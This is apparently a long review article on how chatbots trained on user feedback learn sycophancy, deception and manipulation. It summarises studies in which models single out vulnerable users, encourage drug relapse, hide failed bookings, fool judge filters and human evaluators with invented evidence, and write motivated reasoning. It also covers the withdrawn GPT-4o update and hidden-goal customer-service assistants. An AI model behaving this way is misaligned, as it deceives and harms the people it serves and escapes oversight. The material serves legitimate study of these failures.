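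The way the method assigns credit probably contributed to this, because every chatbot reply in a conversation that ranks near the top becomes a positive example. If only two of ten replies won the user over, training still reinforces the other eight. The signal about which replies worked therefore gets weaker as conversations get longer.

The scoring rule could also matter more in these runs. One appendix describes a conversation's score as the sum of its ratings, and another describes it as their average. The two are identical for a single reply, but over ten turns simulated users can leave early, so a sum would reward keeping them in the conversation. Ten replies rated 5 would total 50 and three replies rated 9 would total 27, but an average would rank the shorter conversation higher.

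The ten-step runs are therefore weak evidence about whether longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative. For a fairer test, the researchers could first check that the training method can learn a harmless strategy over ten turns, such as asking questions early to give better advice later. If it can, they could use the same method to compare short and long horizons in therapy talk or action advice.

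## How the trained models singled out vulnerable users

Most people who use a therapy chatbot would probably not reward it for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues also ran their therapy-talk experiment with a mix of "gameable" users, who would reward such encouragement, and users who would not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else ordinary advice.

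### Background notes as a cue

The chatbot could tell the groups apart by the character traits in each user's profile, which served as its notes from earlier conversations. The researchers asked Claude to include a trait implying that the patient was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot for gameable users, and one implying that the patient was independent and could make their own decisions for the others. The rater's instructions also differed, so that only gameable users rewarded encouragement.

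*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on how common these users were. The behaviour showed little sign of weakening even when they made up 2% of users, the smallest share reported.

In one test, notes about the user reversed the advice of a model trained with 10% gameable users. A user who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it, and the model advised strongly against it. The researchers then kept the question the same but added two lines describing the user as overly dependent on the chatbot and inclined to treat its words as absolute truth, and the model recommended the drug.

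### Cues that do not mention gullibility

The word "gullible" is almost an explicit label for the users the model can exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried four other ways of distinguishing the groups, this time with half of the users gameable.

| Difference between the groups | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in the first message, no notes | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the original notes |
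| Subtle differences in the first message, no notes | Struggled to tell users apart with one reply, but managed with two |
| None at the start, so only the conversation could reveal the user's type | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |
| Favourite colour in the notes, red for gameable users and blue for the rest | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the original notes |

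The colour test is the most informative. Liking red is unrelated to wanting approval for a bad decision, so the chatbot can only have learned to connect the two from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may even have slowed the original training, because it made a safety-trained model more careful.

### When being rare protects people

It might seem that a group making up 2% of users is too small to affect training. But the average rating is a sum of two separate parts:

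average rating = 0.02 × rating from gameable users + 0.98 × rating from other users

Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and a warning 4, while the other 98% rate encouragement 2 and a warning 7. Warning everyone gets an average rating of 6.94, and encouraging everyone gets 2.14. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the gameable users and get 7.04. The gain of 0.1 is small, but targeting does not lower the other users' ratings, so the reward does not discourage it.

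The ranking step can also increase a small group's influence. A batch of 160 conversations would contain about three gameable users. If the program ranks everyone together and all three give top ratings, they supply three of the ten positive examples.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share of the data. A service that collects ten million rated conversations would have 200,000 from a group that makes up 2% of its users, which is enough to learn from. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a related study, found that malicious users needed to give only a small amount of feedback to make a model spread incorrect information.

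The argument holds only if the chatbot can recognize gameable users. With the ratings above, it gains 5 points by encouraging a gameable user and loses 5 by encouraging anyone else, so encouragement raises its expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, a slight hint is enough. When 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The four extra tests all used an even split, so they don't show that a chatbot would act on weak cues when only 2% of users are gameable.

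Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when the cue is mostly missing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model could not see which users wanted this, and the opening message gave little indication. The team then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

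The chatbot became more likely to side with everybody, rather than targeting the validation-seekers. The original model told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked for it and by 13 among those who made no request. The chatbot still distinguished between people who were and weren't at fault about as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often.

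When the team stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot did target users by goal. It sided with at least 96% of posters seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. This supports Williams and colleagues' finding that models target users when a cue is visible. It also suggests that being rare does protect people when the cue is hidden. The lowest non-zero share that Zhang and colleagues tested was 12%, but if the same slope held at a 2% share, endorsement would rise by less than one point.

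The two studies may disagree about arbitrary cues. Zhang and colleagues also marked the validation-seekers with a meaningless tag, and the chatbot did not learn to target them. But they tested this in only one run, in which the chatbot had learned a different way of earning reward, so they leave open whether the cue has to be meaningful.

### Averages and standard tests

Targeting is hard to see in overall figures. If a model goes from never to always showing a behaviour with 2% of users, the average rate across all users rises by only two percentage points.

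Suppose a company uses a judge model to look for harmful replies, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It flags 5% of conversations before the chatbot is trained and 6.9% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need to check about 2,400 conversations from each version of the chatbot. A handful would be enough if it looked only at gameable users, but it would have to know who they were, and it probably wouldn't think to sort users by a trait like favourite colour.

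Standard safety tests have a further problem, because their prompts usually contain no gameable users at all. Williams and colleagues ran three such tests:

- A sycophancy test with 1,070 quiz questions measures whether a model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- Another sycophancy test checks whether a model's feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions becomes kinder when the user claims to like or have written the work.
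- A toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each.

Scores barely changed, even for many of the models trained entirely on gameable users. Scores got slightly worse after training on therapy talk and political questions. After training on action advice, measured sycophancy fell even though the model gave more harmful advice. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

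The missing cue can't be the whole explanation, because some models that treated every user badly also passed the tests. A chatbot can hide a failed booking without agreeing that a wrong quiz answer is right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, too, most sycophancy scores stayed within about 4 points of the original model's, while endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Their chatbot had changed its behaviour towards everyone, so the tests must have missed the change because they measured a different behaviour.

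In a comment under the LessWrong summary, a member of the team guessed that the models would look much more sycophantic and toxic if testers added the vulnerable-user notes to every test prompt. The methamphetamine check is consistent with that guess, but such a test works only if the tester already knows the cue.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour, and neither worked reliably.

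The first was to mix in ordinary safety-training data, which rewards harmless replies and penalizes harmful ones. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those scores could conclude that it had fixed a chatbot that still encouraged drug use.

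This failure may have the same cause as the targeting. General safety data looks different from a therapy conversation that includes notes on the patient, so a model can learn to be careful on the safety data while still indulging the patient, without losing reward in either setting.

The second approach used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The team tried four versions, including one with a list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best across the settings.

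In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that remained. Suppose the filter removes every reply that tells a user to gamble. Among the remaining replies, one that sympathizes with the urge to gamble still gets a better rating than one that warns about debt. Training therefore makes the chatbot more indulgent, and it may eventually produce replies that the filter would have removed. If this explanation is right, a company would have to remove the harmful examples and also check what behavior the harmless ones encourage.

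The judge missed much of the harmful behaviour in booking assistance and action advice. The researchers had expected filtering to work for bookings, because the judge could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding errors from the user was a form of deception. After filtered training, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking without being told to. One user wanted to fly to Bali and mentioned being nervous about the monkeys at its temples. The model's written plan was to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, which a judge could easily mistake for considerate advice.

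### Reasoning that justified the reward

The Bali plan comes from tests in which Williams and colleagues asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models wrote no reasoning during training, so the ratings never directly rewarded it.

Training on user ratings changed the Llama model's reasoning about a failed flight search. The original model's reasoning included a plan to apologize for the error. After training, the model's notes described mentioning the error as "not helpful".

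The team looked most closely at therapy talk, using a model trained with 10% gameable users. One user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because of exhaustion. When his notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model's reasoning presented a small dose as the way to keep his income. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, the reasoning included a warning about relapse and a plan for alternatives.

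The reasoning almost always appealed to the user's own good. In rare cases it stated outright that the aim was to exploit the user's vulnerability. The researchers also wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user, and only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. They call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

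The written reasoning would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if it reflected how the model arrived at its replies. Williams and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion, because earlier research found that such text can misrepresent what produced the answer. Their instructions also repeatedly asked the model to explain its motives, since milder instructions had produced vague reasoning. When a model trained to give bad advice is pressed for reasons, it has to write something, so it's hard to tell whether the stated reason motivated the advice or was made up to justify it. The examples are also qualitative, with no count of how often each kind of reasoning occurred.

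*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studied the same pattern more systematically. Carroll had also co-led the 2024 study. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in five settings, having it write out its reasoning during training, and then gave it instructions that conflicted with what it had learned. In one setting, training rewarded the model for recommending an immediate payoff, and the later instructions were to prefer a delayed one. In all five settings, the model increasingly disregarded the instructions and wrote reasons why its answer satisfied them. A judge model rated how strained this reasoning was on a five-point scale. In 46 of 50 cases, its rating was within one point of an author's. The reasoning sometimes misled a small monitoring model but rarely a larger one.

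These results confirm that training can distort a model's justifications, and show that this also happens with harmless choices about money. They don't show whether models target vulnerable users, because none of the five settings included such users.

### Eleven models and a different training method

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran the most direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three settings (therapy talk, action advice and political questions) so that half of the users in each were gameable, then trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more each model exploited gameable users than other users.

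Models learned to treat gameable users differently from other users in all three settings. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and exploitation) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

To find out why, the team changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the team also described gameable users as vulnerable and removed the differences in how the two groups wrote. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but also pick up subtle cues better, such as a message that seems to ask for approval. This fits the colour test, in which models learned faster to exploit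 users when the notes did not call those users gullible.

The therapy-talk result weakens the 2024 finding somewhat, because the 2% experiment used that setting. Some of the difference probably comes from the training method. Williams and colleagues ranked replies to many different users, so one rare harmful reply could become a positive example. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which here compared five replies to the same prompt. If all five are cautious, training has no harmful reply to reinforce. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models, which suggests that safety training, not just size, had kept harmful replies rare.

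The models could also earn good ratings from the simulated users in harmless ways. For example, asking the user questions raised ratings in therapy talk and action advice. But each run used only 600 training prompts, so longer training might have led the models to the harmful replies too. Neither Eshuijs and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a share of vulnerable users as low as 2%, so the 2024 study is still the only evidence for its most striking result.

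### Ratings after the outcome

A company could ask for the rating later instead of filtering bad examples. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this in which users give feedback after a simulation of what happens next. In a simulated marketplace, training on immediate feedback steadily raised users' satisfaction while the true value they received fell sharply. The chatbot learned to claim falsely that products met a user's requirements, such as 8K resolution. Training on feedback given after the simulation raised the true value, and the chatbot told users when a product didn't meet their requirements.

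This should help most with lies like the invented festival pass, since the user eventually finds out. It is less certain to help the chef who wants heroin, because the simulation would have to predict the damage and he would have to blame the chatbot for it. If he still felt the relapse was justified, he would give the same high rating as before.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists two other approaches from 2025, rewards that specifically target deception and signals from a model's self-monitoring. Rewards against deception may work better for the booking case than for therapy talk, because a chatbot can encourage a harmful wish without saying anything false.

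Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing the chatbot for siding with users who had not wanted validation. The effect varied between runs, and in one run the chatbot sided more often with people who had asked for honesty. Leaving the validation-seekers out of training did work, and their main model stayed at its original level. In a simulation, the researchers know who those users are, but a company would have to identify them among its customers before discarding their ratings.

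## Feedback-trained chatbots and real people, 2023 to 2026

In the 2024 experiments, a language model simulated the users who rated the chatbot. Real people may be more or less susceptible to flattery than those simulated users. Since 2023, researchers and companies have studied real people at several points in the process, from paid workers who compare replies before training to customers who click thumbs-up in a finished product. Hardly any of these studies follow the same people over time to see whether their ratings change the chatbot and whether the changed chatbot then changes them.

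### Raters' taste for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for patterns in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, in each of which a paid worker had picked the better of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula for the probability that a worker picks reply A over reply B:

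P(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in KTO. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did about as well.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply workers preferred. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Workers also preferred truthful replies, all else being equal. Because the analysis is correlational, workers may have preferred agreeable replies partly for some quality that the 23 features missed.

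The researchers also tested people's preferences more directly. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, then chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 behaved similarly. It scored the endorsement above the explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time across all misconceptions.

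The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Users who do might like the correction less. If so, their thumbs-up clicks would reward agreement more than the workers' paid comparisons do.

Training on such preferences does not always increase sycophancy, because the preference model also rewards truth. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the Claude 2 preference model scored highest. Two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell as the number of replies grew. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

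The preference model's weakness was clearest when the researchers had it choose among 4,096 replies from a model they had told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply the preference model chose was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

Some sycophancy was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced it through 13 saved versions of open models. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, seldom dropped a correct answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. That training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before moving on to preferences.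 A chatbot that gives in to its users may therefore not have learned to do so from their approval.

### A companion chatbot selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its preprint *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), describes live tests in which some users supplied the training signal and others then talked to the resulting chatbots.

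The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the company had fine-tuned on novels. The chatbot generated four possible replies, and a much smaller reward model scored each one based on the recent conversation. The user saw only the reply with the highest score. The paper describes this selection as a first step towards reinforcement learning. The company did not retrain the chatbot itself.

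The reward models were trained on two signals from users' ordinary behavior. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as not engaging if the user pressed the button for a different reply. The researchers trained one model on each signal and one on both, gave each to a separate group of new users, and compared these groups for 30 days with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

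| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to 13%. The paper gives no absolute figures for retention and is visibly unfinished, with placeholders for some numbers. The abstract also lists an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in the results tables is about 51%.

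The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The gap in retention between the first two rows is only about twice its margin of error, so it may be partly due to chance. Still, it fits the view that platforms care about return visits and can't infer them from time spent alone.

Ratings also differed from engagement. Of the replies that users rated, 84.3% received the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. One trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies did more to lengthen conversations than finding the best ones.

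All of the reward models had short horizons. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message or two, and the researchers found that requiring more messages did not help. Choosing replies this way still affected whether people used the app a month later. The system was close to myopic, in the sense used for recommenders, and the change in retention was a side effect.

The reason people came back is much less clear. Four replies from a chatbot trained on novels vary in how coherent and entertaining they are, and picking the best may just have made a better product. It may also have favoured replies that made users feel guilty about leaving. Usage figures look the same in both cases. Chai could learn more by having people compare the chosen replies with the rejected ones, and by asking users from each group a month later how they felt about the time they spent.

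### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured people's beliefs rather than their engagement. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers in both tasks, so they could check whether training on human approval made the models more accurate or only more convincing.

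For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' replies. The programming task had too little human data for a reward model. People in a pilot checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

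Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which version they were looking at. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work accepted as correct |
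|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, where each question had only two possible answers, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

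Evaluators accepted the trained models' incorrect work for several reasons. People found the reading model's invented evidence more believable than the original model's. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluators' first test.

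The researchers also used the same general method to train models on the true answers instead of the imperfect rewards. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. This suggests that the models trained on imperfect rewards became misleading because those rewards favoured work that looked right, rather than as a side effect of any further training.

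Real people judged the models' final work but did not rate it during training. The programming model had no human rater at all. It learned to pass two easy tests, and what it learned also fooled people. This makes the result stronger in one way, because the models learned to exploit weaknesses in a stand-in for human raters, and the real evaluators happened to share those weaknesses.

The time limit probably helped the models. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's own argument and quotations. Many chatbot users do the same, but an expert with several hours might not be fooled. The study measured beliefs about whether an answer was correct, so it provides no evidence of a preference shift.

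### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a large company adding users' ratings to its training and then withdrawing the result. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage until it could withdraw the update.

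The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without anybody deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 6 and a flattering one 4, while a signal based on users' clicks scores them 5 and 9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply wins by 5.8 to 5.0. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 6.0 to 5.6. With the same individual scores, the flattering reply wins whenever clicks make up more than a third of the reward.

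OpenAI does not attribute the shift towards sycophancy to user feedback alone. It says that this feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, which "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that the model's memory of a user makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could measure the new feedback signal's contribution by training the same model with and without it and keeping everything else the same, but its account reports no such test.

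Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was not entirely new to ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published before the full account, describes it as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. OpenAI admits there that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for different reasons. Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small live test also went well, but it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions.

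That live test had much the same weakness as the training. If people give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a test that counts those clicks. The company has since said it will measure sycophancy before each release and block a release over concerns about behaviour, even if the ratings look good.

### How flattery is rated, and what people think afterwards

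OpenAI's account leaves open whether the flattery changed anyone. Most research on sycophancy has not addressed this either. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for not evaluating how people perceive the behaviour, even though flattery only makes sense in relation to a person.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

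The same replies earned higher ratings and changed people's judgement of a matter that was important to them, two effects that the other studies measured separately. A company that trained on those ratings would therefore reward replies that change people's judgement. The experiments did not test this, because the researchers made the chatbots sycophantic themselves instead of training them on the participants' ratings. The observed change was also limited to people's beliefs about one quarrel and what they intended to do about it, and it may not have lasted or affected what they later did.

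Anthropic looked for related patterns in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, and Claude writing a personal message that the user then apparently sends word for word.

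Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still mean up to 1,500 cases in this sample. They were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential.

Real users gave higher ratings to potentially harmful conversations, as the simulations with gameable users had assumed. But nobody randomly assigned people to these conversations. Users who come for validation may give high ratings whatever the chatbot says, and people who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. The harm is also only potential, since a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

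### How often a chatbot manipulates and how well it works

Researchers often look for manipulation in transcripts by counting suspicious tactics, which would be a good measure of the danger if more tactics meant more influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether this is true with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

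Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third then read cards about it that favoured one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics with half of these people. With the others, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented.

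A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Even so, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views or acted on them in the policy experiments. Both versions outperformed the cards on most measures.

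Results for the other topics were more mixed. In finance, instructing the chatbot to manipulate made people more likely to become surer of a view they already leaned towards, but no more likely to switch sides or invest their bonus. In health, the same instructions did make people more likely to switch sides. The finding is therefore only that the frequency of manipulation does not reliably predict its success, not that manipulation doesn't work.

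Ordinary argument may account for most of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual information in a chatbot's replies affected persuasion more than personalization or model size did. If that is also true here, adding guilt and urgency to an already persuasive case might change little.

People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have used guilt because a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

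The 2024 experiments with simulated users mostly counted harmful or deceptive replies. The main lesson for research on feedback is that these counts may not accurately measure a chatbot's effect on real people, since one that gives twice as many such replies doesn't necessarily have twice the effect.

### Manipulation by instruction and poisoned feedback

Gemini's manipulation in these experiments came from its instructions. Nobody had rewarded it for persuading earlier participants, so the results can't show what a chatbot learns from ratings. A habit learned from feedback is harder to remove than a bad instruction, which a company can delete in a minute, because the habit is part of the model.

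Businesses that build on another company's model may give it hidden instructions to pursue a business goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. In one example, a customer must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a business goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When the operator gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

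To measure whether assistants exploited what customers told them, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then compared how much the hidden goal increased exploitation in each case:

targeting = increase for vulnerable customers − increase for the matched customers

Among nine open models with a plainly stated goal, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's choice, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted that choice in at most about 2% of replies.

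Most of these models singled people out when given a one-sentence goal, without any feedback from gullible users. Presumably they had already learned from human writing which arguments suit an anxious or cash-strapped customer. But the customers were scripted, and the study measured only what the assistants wrote, not whether anyone would have taken the voucher.

There is some evidence that real people would rate a manipulative chatbot well. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. If 20% would have chosen it anyway, that increase would bring the share to between 56% and 67%. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so ratings would not have exposed the manipulation. A company that trained a model on those ratings could teach it to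 manipulate people without being instructed to.

Someone who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell whether the operator instructed the manipulation. Even when given no goal, the open models pushed customers towards the option the operator later chose in 13.9% of replies. Jiang and colleagues trained software to separate these spontaneous pushes from instructed ones. The software worked well when the operator had stated the goal openly, but did little better than chance when the instructions also told the assistant to hide the goal and sound neutral. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies got 56% and 66% right.

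Users can also manipulate the model by deliberately poisoning its feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a single ordinary user could plant false claims this way without noticeably lowering the model's scores on a general test of ability. The model has not learned what pleases its users here, because the person giving the ratings wants to mislead everyone else.

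## How far simulated users stand in for real people

In the simulations, recommenders and chatbots learned to influence users because the researchers had designed the simulated users so that influencing them increased the systems' reward. That is a fair way to test a training method, but real people may respond differently. Experiments with people support some of the simulations' assumptions much better than others.

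### The assumption behind each result

| Simulation | Why influencing users pays | The researchers' own caveat |
|---|---|---|
| News service, Krueger and colleagues | Seeing an article always raises interest in its topic, which makes clicks easier to predict | The shift happens "by construction" |
| Political posts, Kasirzadeh and Evans | Posts from the other side make users click more on their own side | The environment is "highly abstracted" |
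| Slates of items, Carroll and colleagues | Users with certain tastes choose more predictably | "not all real settings will necessarily have that property" |
| Chatbots, Williams and colleagues | Some users give good ratings to harmful replies | The feedback is "not representative of real user feedback for all settings" |

Krueger and colleagues based their rule on the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a false news story before judge it to be more accurate. They assume these people also become more interested in similar stories, but the evidence they cite is about beliefs rather than the tastes they simulate. The rule also doesn't account for boredom, because interest rises even if the user ignores the article. The field experiments on MovieLens, TipTop and the Chinese video platform did not measure how much one recommendation changes someone's taste, so there is no human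 figure to compare with the program's increase of 0.003 per visit.

In the simulated news service, users also return more often when the top article interests them. Kalra's experiment supports this assumption, since people spent less time on TipTop once it stopped personalizing their feeds. The simulation's main result holds only if the audience changes faster than individual interests do, and the TipTop findings loosely fit that condition. Time on the app fell within a month, while a later survey found no difference in political attitudes, although attitudes are not the same as interests.

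### Posts from the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans took their polarization rule from work by the sociologist Christopher Bail. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the opposing political side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed a conservative one moved slightly to the left, but not by a statistically significant amount. The simulation nonetheless applies the same rule to both sides.

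Later experiments give the rule less support. When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded posts on Facebook for three months, the share of posts from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and affective polarization did not change. Under the simulation's rule, seeing twelve opposing political posts nearly doubles how often the strong left user clicks on left-wing posts. If about 7% of the additional opposing posts were political, as in the median Facebook feed, someone who saw 27 posts a day would have seen twelve extra opposing political posts by the end of the experiment. The experiment should easily have detected an effect as large as the simulated one.

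This comparison is imperfect because the same people also saw fewer posts from their own side, which could have offset a polarizing effect. They also reacted more keenly to the like-minded posts that remained. The simulation's rule would predict this, but the way Facebook selected the posts is a simpler explanation.

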